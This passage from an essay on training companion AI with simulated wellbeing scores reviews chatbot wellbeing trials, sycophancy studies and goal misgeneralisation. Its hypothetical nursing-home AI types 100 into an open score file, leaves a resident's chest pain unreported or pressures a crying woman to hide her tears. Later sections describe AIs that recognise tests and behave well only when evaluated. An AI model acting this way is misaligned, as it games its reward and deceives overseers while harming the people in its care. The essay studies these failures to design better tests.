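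At follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem with the AI said they had taken its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% still said they had taken the advice. People may not follow just any advice, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

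People who received advice were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, their wellbeing was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's, on a scale where one unit should be roughly a standard deviation. By follow-up the gap was 0.02, which could easily be chance. Giving the AI personal details about the user raised later wellbeing by 0.05 compared with withholding them, but this only brought those users level with the hobby group.

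Luettgau and colleagues found similar improvements among people who followed the AI's advice and people who followed tips about their hobbies. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who did not. Their wellbeing scores also improved more. People who followed the hobby tips reported the same extra point, and their wellbeing rose at least as much. Without the hobby group, the advice would have looked rather effective. One explanation for the similar results is that people who act on suggestions were already ready to change something. Asking users whether the AI's advice helped would not reveal this.

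Every participant in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. Wellbeing rose briefly in both groups, then returned to about where it had started. By follow-up, between 6% and 8% of participants had become clearly more depressed or anxious, with similar rates in every condition. The participants were ordinary adults having one conversation, with a filter that blocked harmful advice, so the result is only weakly reassuring about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

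### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

One conversation might be too little to change anybody's life. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They asked about liking, mood and later wellbeing.

They wanted to vary only how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They therefore generated thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other formal and distant, and used them to train a steering vector $v$, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, they replaced the activity $A$ with

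$$A + \lambda v$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the model joke, claim to have experiences and show interest in the user, while a negative $\lambda$ makes it formal and cool. Participants were randomly assigned one of five settings from −1 to +1. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their own feelings or UK policy, with a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

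The table compares the warm settings with the cool ones. Ratings are out of 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations.

| What the researchers asked about | Warm minus cool |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
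| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (could be chance) |

People liked the warm chatbot more and left its conversations in a slightly better mood, but after a month they were no better off. The evidence that their emotional health did not differ is fairly strong, because the margin of error is only 0.05 in either direction.

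In the first session, people found the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cool one, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Users of the warm chatbot had grown a little bored with it, while users of the cool one had slowly come to like theirs. The improvement in mood also faded. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single sessions, which developers normally train on, overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

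They also argue that wanting the chatbot became separate from liking it, as happens in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. But 68% of all participants wanted it more and 41% liked it less, so we would expect 28% to show both even if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, and one more for every 11 if they also discussed their feelings instead of politics. Calling this dependency would be premature, because the study measured wanting with a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations had finished.

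Discussing feelings didn't help either. After a month, people who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had just one session. Compared with that group, the policy debaters had slightly better emotional health at the end of the month, and the people who discussed their feelings had about the same. People weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, but the pattern suggests that a month of talking about feelings did no harm and that the time might have been better spent on something else.

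Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and the chatbot put people off at +1. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer each year. Raising the warmth setting from −1.5 to +1.5 also raised the steered model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%.

### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

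Three experiments then tested 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Afterwards, those it had endorsed felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated the chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

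In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a single reply. The effects on people's sense of being in the right and on their willingness to make up were larger here. Changing the reply's tone from warm to machine-like made no difference to either, nor did telling people that a human had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

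Cheng and colleagues measured whether people liked the conversation and what they intended to do next, but not their mood or wellbeing. Participants gave every answer right after the conversation, and the "dependence" in the paper's title means a stated intention to come back. The experiments had no neutral chatbot because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In the live conversations, some participants may also have been in the right.

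Still, people are probably not better off in general when they are less willing to end a quarrel, and the friend or sister they are quarrelling with probably isn't either. A score for the user's own mood doesn't measure the effect on that other person.

### Ratings in ordinary use

Experiments with paid volunteers may not reflect what people do with a chatbot of their own accord. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, those that could seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

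In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

These ratings measure only how much people liked a conversation. People choose which conversations to rate, and the tool had access to only one conversation at a time, so what people did next was usually missing from its data. In a few cases, users said what they had done. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written for them, and came back with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

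Others had adopted a conspiracy theory that the AI had confirmed, and had acted on it by ending relationships, moving house or confronting the supposed conspirators. Most of them expressed no regret, because they still believed the theory. If a developer asked them a month later whether the chatbot had helped, they might well say yes. A later score catches more of the harms that people come to notice, but, like Ruth's questionnaire, it misses harms that depend on people being deceived.

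### Trials in which people got better

Chatbots built for therapy have a better record. Their trials measure symptoms weeks after the first conversation, which comes much closer to showing whether people are better off. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | College students | Information only | After 2 weeks, depression had fallen more (by about 0.44), with no clear difference in anxiety |
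| Therabot | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | Waiting list | After a month of treatment, symptoms had fallen more, and concerns about weight were still lower at 8 weeks |
| A model from Slingshot AI | 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety | None | After 10 weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 and anxiety by 0.79 |

The Woebot result comes from *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies that found consistent short-term falls in depression and mixed results for anxiety. Heinz and colleagues' 2025 test of Therabot is the best-known trial of a chatbot that composes its own replies. According to *The Digital Mirror*, the treatment lasted a month. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* describes the trial as a landmark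 but calls for larger ones that compare such chatbots with another active treatment.

That demand is reasonable because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the chatbot later. A trial with a waiting list can show that the chatbot is better than waiting, but not that its therapy matters, since an hour a week with any friendly program might do as much. The hobby group in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows how different a result can look when the comparison group also had someone or something to talk to.

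The largest effects in the table, from Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, are the hardest to interpret because the study had no comparison group and all participants had at least moderate symptoms when they joined. People tend to sign up for help when they are at their worst, and many would have improved in ten weeks anyway. The average also combines different outcomes, since Hull and colleagues put 57.2% of participants in a group that did not respond, 37.1% in one that improved and 5.7% in one that improved rapidly. Some of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes the model. The study followed participants for up to twelve months, much longer than the other trials, but without a comparison group, even a lasting improvement could have another cause.

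Some newer trials compare therapy chatbots with general ones, which is a more demanding test. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This design can separate the benefit of therapy from that of chatting. But with about 62 people in each group, it can reliably detect only differences of half a standard deviation or more, and the difference between two competent chatbots is probably smaller.

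In a study of 45 students, *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills with a general-purpose chatbot and a set of web pages. The students' messages became more positive with the mindfulness chatbot than with the general-purpose one, by 0.99 standard deviations. A difference that large in wellbeing would be enormous, but this one is in the wording of messages, and Ye and colleagues say it doesn't establish any clinical benefit. Of the results from human participants, this one most resembles *RLVER*'s reward, since both scores depend on how someone sounds in the conversation.

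The therapy trials do not contradict the two large British ones. Participants in the therapy trials had symptoms that could improve, whereas many people in a representative sample are already doing reasonably well. The therapy participants also used the chatbots for weeks, and the chatbots gave them things to do between sessions. Cognitive behavioural therapy often includes behavioural activation, in which a depressed person plans worthwhile activities and then does them. Such a plan can keep helping after the conversation ends, even though making it may not be much fun.

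### Rewarding the mood at the last turn

If the simulated people in *RLVER* reacted like the participants in these trials, rewarding their final mood would reinforce several behaviours with no lasting benefit.

Training an AI on people's mood at the end of a conversation would favour changing the subject, since people finished in a better state after talking about hobbies than after talking about their problems. If someone mentioned a worrying symptom, the AI would have a reason to steer them towards talking about a hobby instead.

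The emotion score would also favour warmth too much, because it depends on enjoyment and engagement, which are close to what Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate. Every conversation in *RLVER* starts with a new character and no shared history, so the training covers only the equivalent of a first session, when the warm chatbot's advantage was greatest. A simulator that ran for a month could include the later decline if its characters could get bored.

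Agreement is a less certain case, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure mood. But after a conversation about as long as those in *RLVER*, people preferred the chatbot that took their side, and a simulated character who is told he was right will probably end the conversation feeling better.

None of this shows that training on the final mood makes people worse off. In both British trials, one conversation left people in a better mood than the other, but later wellbeing was about the same after both. On that evidence, the final mood is closer to an uninformative reward than a harmful one, although a system optimised hard for it could raise it in ways that no trial has tested. A carer that people enjoy talking to also has some value, even if the effects last only an evening.

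Few if any of the chatbots in these trials were trained with a simulated person's mood as the reward. Kirk and colleagues, for example, steered an existing model without using any reward. A model trained as in *RLVER* might listen to users better than these chatbots do, or it might flatter them more, but nobody has followed up with its users to find out.

The trials also compare group averages, while a reward has to distinguish good replies from bad ones for the same person. People may usually do better later when a reply leaves them in a better mood than another reply would have, even though warm chatbots as a group bring no lasting gain. Luettgau et al. and Kirk et al. both recorded people's state right after a conversation and again weeks later, so their data could at least show whether the people whose mood improved most did better afterwards.

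## What an AI trained this way learns to care about

Suppose a company had solved every problem described so far. Its wellbeing score matches how people are doing weeks later, its simulated people respond as real ones would, and its AI scores highly. The company would know that the AI acts well in the simulator but not what the AI is aiming at, which matters once the AI meets a situation that the simulator never contained. An AI's aim here means whatever its actions tend to bring about across many situations, and doesn't imply that the AI feels anything.

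### Four aims with the same training record

In an invented example, the company trains a night-time companion for nursing homes. A nurse reads the full record of each simulated night, correctly judges how the resident is doing, and types a score into a file. The AI receives that score as its reward.

An AI could earn the maximum reward with any of at least four aims: raising the number in the file, pleasing the nurse, keeping simulated residents well, or helping whoever is in its care. During training, the number goes up only when the nurse is pleased, she is pleased only when the resident is better off, and every resident is simulated. An AI with any of these aims would therefore act the same way and earn the same rewards. The training algorithm uses only actions and rewards, so it can't distinguish between the aims.

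The company then installs the AI in the nursing home where Ruth now lives. One night she tells it she has chest pain. The nurse is asleep down the hall and has said she doesn't want to be woken again. An engineer has left the score file open by mistake. The AI is still connected to the simulator, where a simulated man would like some company.

| Aim | What the AI does first |
|---|---|
| Raise the number | Types 100 into the file |
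| Please the nurse | Lets her sleep and writes her a reassuring note |
| Keep simulated residents well | Talks to the simulated man |
| Help whoever is in its care | Wakes the nurse |

Only waking the nurse helps Ruth. A real system could also have a mixture of these aims, or an aim nobody thought to list.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point about honesty. It proves that an AI may learn to imitate the process that evaluates it, even if the evaluations are always correct during training. Suppose an engineer trains an AI to answer questions and marks every answer correctly. The AI may learn to give the correct answer or the answer the engineer would give. Both are optimal on the training questions, and they differ only on questions the engineer would get wrong. Similarly, an AI trained on a perfect wellbeing score could learn to care about the score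 instead of wellbeing.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation, which is when an AI in a new setting keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An AI that understood what chest pain meant and still wrote the nurse a soothing note would have misgeneralised, while one that didn't understand would merely be incompetent.

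*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the AI still got past the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

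Their formal definition has two conditions. The AI earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of situations and actions, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability that something pursuing a goal would produce that sequence, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the probability that a policy with no particular goal would. The second condition excludes an AI that just flounders. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check. It scores each AI on the suspected wrong goal as well as the right one, in levels where the two come apart. The AIs that did badly on the right goal tended to do well on the wrong one, although training never used it.

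Another game from Langosco and colleagues is closer to care work. The AI earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each chest. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so a key was always worth picking up. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the AI routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. An AI that learned to win lonely people's trust because that used to lead to something better might likewise keep doing so when it no longer serves a purpose.

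More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, even when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an AI trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went to coins anywhere in the level.

This remedy works because the reward in CoinRun depends on reaching the coin, wherever it is placed. In the nursing-home example, the reward depends on the number in the file. The company can vary the residents' ages, illnesses and manners, which should stop the AI from learning something as narrow as "praise people". But if the number ever stopped matching the resident's wellbeing during training, the algorithm would reward the AI for raising the number. No amount of variety among simulated residents can teach the AI that real ones matter too, because the training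 contains no real ones.

The result then depends largely on which aim is easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an AI to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of text about people helping one another, so "help this person" may be easier for them to learn than "raise a number in a file", particularly if they never see the file. But *RLVER* offers an even easier aim, which is to get cheerful messages. Its simulated people write each line in a mood that matches their current score, so an AI with this aim would do as well as one that aimed to make people feel better, and it would get feedback from the messages at every turn.

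The clearest demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation still come from games, where researchers can list the possible goals and separate them. For language models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers correct more often. The report treats this as a flaw in the reward, since evaluators rewarded answers that convinced them. An AI that misgeneralised from a perfect reward could behave the same way, and users would have trouble telling whether the reward or the generalisation was at fault.

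### Parents as an example of learned care

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, yet few parents think about this when they get up at night for a crying child. Human love therefore aims at something other than what natural selection selected for. Some people who work on AI safety find this encouraging, because blind trial and error has produced strong creatures that devote themselves to weak ones, and perhaps training could do so again.

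They argue that a general drive to care may even be easier to find than a set of fixed responses. No short list of rules covers everything a parent has to do, which includes recognising the child, foreseeing dangers (including those the child creates) and working out what it needs without being able to read its mind. The drive also survives large changes in surroundings. Stray cats, for example, raise kittens in modern cities.

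One proposal is to look for such a "caring drive" in a simulated world. An agent would first earn reward by staying alive. Once a weaker agent appeared beside it, the reward would depend only on how long the weaker agent survived. If good carers emerged, researchers would change the surroundings to see whether the care persisted, search the network for the mechanism, and try to rebuild it so that it was directed at people. The proposal did not include an experiment, and survival time is a proxy for how well the weaker agent is doing.

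Critics think evolution may have given parents a much cruder instinct. Parents find a baby's crying unpleasant and its smile pleasant, and on this view they learn most of the rest from their culture. A far more capable system with only this instinct would pursue smiles. A smile is a kind of wellbeing score, so copying the instinct would recreate the designers' original problem. Critics also doubt that the experiment would be ready in time, because it might require simulating thousands of generations of creatures that are already very intelligent.

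Defenders reply that parents keep caring for about twenty-five years and will accept tears today so that the child is happier later. They add that parents' mistakes more often come from a lack of knowledge than a lack of goodwill. This is true of many parents, but it doesn't show that the goodwill is innate. If parents learn it mostly from culture, a language model, which learns from human writing, may be better placed to learn it than a simulated mother who learns everything by trial and error.

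### Empathy as a useful mistake

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a self-described "pretty speculative" essay, argues that empathy arises by default from the way brains predict reward, without a special drive.

An animal cannot try every situation in advance, so its brain learns to estimate how good or bad a situation will be. Suppose the brain represents a situation with two features, each 0 or 1: $p$, that somebody is in pain, and $m$, that the somebody is me. It predicts the reward as

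$$\hat r = w_p\,p + w_m\,m$$

So far, the animal has learned only from its own experience. Being in pain ($p=1$, $m=1$) brought −10, and not being in pain ($p=0$, $m=1$) brought 0. The weights that fit are $w_p = -10$ and $w_m = 0$, so when the animal sees another in pain ($p=1$, $m=0$), it again predicts −10. This beneficial goal misgeneralisation gives it the same reason to end the other's pain as to end its own.

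The essay points out that rats will give up food if the lever that delivers it also shocks another rat. It predicts more empathy for creatures that resemble oneself, which matches how people feel about different species.

The weakness is that an animal could learn to correct the mistake. If it watches others suffer and feels nothing, a third feature for "my pain", with a weight of −10 and weights of 0 on the other two, would fit all of its experience. The essay answers that keeping separate concepts for oneself and others would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. That may be true of a complete set of concepts, but one extra feature needs little of either. The essay also accepts that people and other animals readily suppress empathy for rivals and outsiders, and that larger reward models might make finer distinctions.

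This kind of empathy starts from concern for one's own state, which a chatbot trained on simulated wellbeing lacks because its reward was never based on its own pain. The essay expresses the hope that training on human text will lead an AI to represent people's states much as it represents its own. But the AI would need some concern for its own state before that concern could extend to anyone else. Designers could supply that concern, as Yoshida and Man did when they gave their agents an energy level.

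### Gopnik's account of caregiving

In her column *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik observes that most theories of cooperation involve independent people who trade off their interests. A carer, such as a father looking after a helpless infant, instead extends his own interests to include the infant's. Gopnik regards this as a difficult intellectual task as well as a feeling.

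This is similar in form to coupling agents' drives, where an agent counts its partner's hunger as part of its own. But Gopnik's carers also try to turn a creature who can't make decisions into one who can, and who may then reject the carer's values. No hunger gauge measures that ability. An AI that had learned to keep people's scores high would have no reason to welcome their independence if it made the scores fall.

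A columnist on TechCentral.ie objects that Hinton's phrase "maternal instincts" assumes care is feminine. Gopnik's account avoids this objection because she counts grandparents, teachers and therapists as carers.

She offers no training method, and her column is as much about how people might raise intelligent machines as about how machines might look after people. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, adds that care usually develops in close personal relationships. That is a problem for training like *RLVER*'s, in which the AI starts every conversation with no shared history. It could learn to be kind to strangers but would get no practice in supporting the same person for years.

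### Whether care needs a living body

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could care at all. Human goals and values grew out of bodies that can be hungry, hurt or lonely, and on this view a machine without such a body has no real emotions. The philosopher Paul Thagard lists competence, relatedness to other people and autonomy as the main human psychological needs. In *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026), he takes seriously the possibility that "machines without human needs" could be moral agents. If human care depends on such needs, a machine that lacks them could imitate a carer's behaviour without having a carer's reasons to continue once the behaviour was no longer rewarded.

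In 2021, Thagard gave the leading AI models low ratings on a list of abilities that included emotions, and he expected the gaps to take centuries to fill. He now writes, "I have never been so wrong so fast." His mistake shows that predictions about what machines can do can be badly wrong, but a machine could acquire every human ability and still have no needs.

One reply is that language models already contain something that works like emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as frustration and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations follow the emotional tone of the conversation and influence what the model writes. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" and does not claim that Claude feels anything.

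*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives several reasons for caution about inferring emotions from a model's internal states. A model may represent fear because a character in a story is afraid. It may also have learned the relations between fear, anger and shame from human text without having any emotions itself. Better evidence of emotion in the model would be internal states that change with its own history and circumstances and can't be fully explained by human text.

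Whether the AI wakes the nurse matters more for Ruth than whether it feels anything. The biological argument doesn't rule out that a machine without feelings could do this reliably, but it removes one reason to expect care to appear unless someone builds it in. However warmly a chatbot writes, we can't assume it has known pain and loneliness, as we usually can with a human carer.

### Relief and concern

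Even a system that did respond to suffering might respond in the wrong way. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson distinguished personal distress, in which someone is upset by another person's pain and wants their own upset to stop, from empathic concern, in which they feel for the other person and want them to be better off.

Distress and concern can both make people help, so Batson and his colleagues separated them by letting some people leave easily. Participants watched a young woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Those who felt mainly distress tended to leave if they could and to help if they would otherwise have to keep watching, while those who felt mainly concern usually helped either way. The two groups clearly behaved differently, though psychologists still argue about whether the concern is wholly unselfish.

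An AI that earns reward for its own relief is in the same position as the distressed participants. Suppose Ruth is crying and her distress is 8 out of 10. The AI's reward is the fall in the distress it perceives, minus the effort it spends. The last column shows what the reward would be if it counted the fall in Ruth's actual distress instead. All the numbers are made up.

| Response | Effort | Ruth's distress afterwards | Distress the AI perceives | Reward for relief | Reward for helping Ruth |
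|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what is wrong and comfort her | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leave the room | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 | −1 |
| Persuade her to stop crying in front of it | 1 | 9 | 1 | 6 | −2 |

An AI rewarded for its own relief from a woman's crying would leave her. If the designers prevented it from leaving, it would persuade her to hide her tears, and anyone who measured its success by how much crying it saw would think it was doing well. If it could neither leave nor get her to hide her tears, it would comfort her, and we couldn't tell whether it was pursuing its own relief or her wellbeing.

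Yoshida and Man's coupled agents couldn't look away from a hungry partner, and the partner couldn't hide its hunger. Their experiments therefore show that coupling produces help when helping is the only way to get relief. But many people who need care hide their suffering. An AI that had learned to aim for cheerful messages would accept "I'm fine, thanks" from a man who only wanted to end the conversation, and it might learn to make such conversations easy to end.

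Understanding a person's feelings doesn't prevent this. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* distinguishes the ability to model other minds from any wish to help them, and notes that the ability would be just as useful to a purely self-interested planner. An AI that understood Ruth better would also be better at talking her out of crying.

### When the AI can tell that it is in a simulation

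Good behaviour in training is evidence of a good aim only if an AI with a bad aim would sometimes have behaved differently. An AI with a bad aim that can recognise a simulation may behave well throughout training.

Suppose testers invent situations in which helping the resident would not raise the score. A caring AI passes 95% of these tests. A score-seeking AI that takes the situation for real passes only 10%, but one that recognises a test expects the testers to be watching for care, so it also passes 95%. If it recognises tests with probability $q$, each pass multiplies the odds that the AI cares by

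$$\frac{0.95}{0.95\,q + 0.10\,(1-q)}$$

| Chance of recognising the test | Effect of one pass on the odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | Multiplied by 9.5 |
| 50% | Multiplied by 1.8 |
| 90% | Multiplied by 1.1 |
| 100% | No change |

More tests would help if the AI recognised each one by chance, but not much if they all shared a giveaway, because an AI that noticed it once would probably notice it every time. Simulated people have giveaways, such as stating all their needs at the start and rarely complaining.

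Since 2025, AI developers and outside testers have repeatedly reported that advanced models sometimes write in their private reasoning that they are probably being tested, and that this can affect what they do. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, so these remarks alone don't show how often models recognise tests.

An AI's ability to recognize simulations can cause trouble even if the AI isn't cunning. If every person in training has the marks of a simulation, the AI may learn to be careful only with people who have those marks, and treat real people as it did before training. It could also mistake a real person for a simulated one. After thousands of invented emergencies, it might take Ruth's chest pain for another one, and if it cared only about real people, it would have less reason to hurry.

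### What would count as evidence of care

The most direct evidence that the AI cares about people would be that it helps them even when it expects this to lower its score. In the nursing-home example, testers could tell the AI that a fault in the scoring program will subtract 20 points for any call to a doctor tonight. A resident then describes the symptoms of a stroke. If the AI cares about the resident more than the points, it will call the doctor anyway.

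The testers would have to make sure that the AI had understood the warning, since an AI that didn't know calling would lower its score might call in order to raise it. They would also have to keep the result out of the training, or the AI would be trained not to call.

A call would still not show whether the AI wanted to help the resident or to impress the testers. To find out, the testers could have the person who scores the AI ask for something bad for the resident, such as a quiet night, when the AI has no reason to think anybody else will check. To distinguish concern from relief, they could give it a resident who says she is fine but has stopped eating, and see whether it asks another question instead of pleasantly saying goodnight. If another resident needed the AI less each week because she had made friends, an AI that cared about her would let their conversations dwindle, even if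 those conversations had been its only source of points.

Each of these tests can distinguish only between aims its designers thought of. Langosco and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much simpler AI, which ran to the end of CoinRun levels. Its aim might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end, and they needed further experiments to establish that it was to move right. They also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different proxies. A chatbot could similarly have one part that predicts scores and another that steers it towards grateful replies, so it would be a mistake to look for a single true aim. Testers would do better to ask in which situations the chatbot helps people, and to include many where helping brings it no reward.

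## How a simulated wellbeing score can be checked and limited

Even an AI that cares about people can be wrong about what helps them, and its developer usually can't wait years to find out. Medical researchers have long had the same problem. A trial of a drug to prevent strokes may need thousands of patients and many years, so they often measure blood pressure instead. They have rules for when a quick measurement can replace the outcome that matters, but they have sometimes made serious mistakes in choosing one.

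### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for how a patient "feels, functions, or survives" (FDA, *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*). Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA based 45% of its new drug approvals on a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. These trials are typically smaller and shorter, so they give less information about harms.

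In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of whether a surrogate is good enough. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* sets out four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the real outcome are correlated.
4. The treatment has no remaining effect on the real outcome once the analysis takes the surrogate into account.

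If $T$ is the real outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment, the fourth condition is roughly

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

*Informed decision‐making* gives the original version, which concerns the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time. Both versions require patients with the same surrogate reading to have the same prospects, whichever treatment they received.

The stroke patient's mood questionnaire fails this condition. He would score 9 after nine hours of soothing and no rehabilitation, and 8.94 after ten hours split evenly between the two. His wellbeing would be 3 in the first case and 8.94 in the second, so nobody can tell from the score how he is doing without also knowing what kind of care he had.

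Few surrogates could pass the test in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. In practice, researchers check whether the remaining effect is statistically significant, so a surrogate can pass just because a small trial has too little data to detect that effect. Passing also doesn't prove that improving the surrogate causes the benefit. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. This can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with better readings generally do better, yet the treatment makes patients worse off.

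### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors in the 1980s hoped to prevent sudden deaths by suppressing these beats with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this. It enrolled only patients in whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. The surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, had therefore improved in every patient before the comparison started.

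The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when too many patients taking them died. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final totals after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

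That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs affected the heartbeat as intended, but more patients died of abnormal rhythms. The researchers could not explain why. Fainting and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a later review of flecainide's dangers, reports that the researchers then tested a third drug and stopped that trial in 1992, also because of higher mortality.

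The trial does not show that these drugs harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for applying the result to many kinds of heart disease, although all the patients in the trial had had a heart attack within the previous two years. A surrogate's success or failure is evidence about a particular treatment in a particular group of patients.

The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* warns that whether a surrogate is acceptable depends partly on the disease, the patients and how the drug works. For example, bone density can serve as the main measure for an osteoporosis drug in men, but only after the drug has been shown to prevent spinal fractures in women past menopause. Blood pressure is more widely accepted because many trials with different kinds of drug have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. The FDA drops a surrogate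 that supported an early approval if later trials fail to find the expected benefit. Still, the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points to reviews suggesting that many supposedly validated surrogates lack sufficient evidence of a link to what happens to patients.

A simulated wellbeing score is a weaker surrogate than any of these because it comes from a model of the patient. Unlike an approved drug, the treatment also keeps changing, since each update alters the chatbot's policy and training keeps the changes that raise the score. Showing that the score tracks wellbeing under the untrained chatbot is therefore like showing that a surrogate works for one drug. The developer has to check again after training, as they would for a new drug. If the score's gains matched real gains across many differently trained chatbots, it might eventually deserve the kind of trust that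 blood pressure has.

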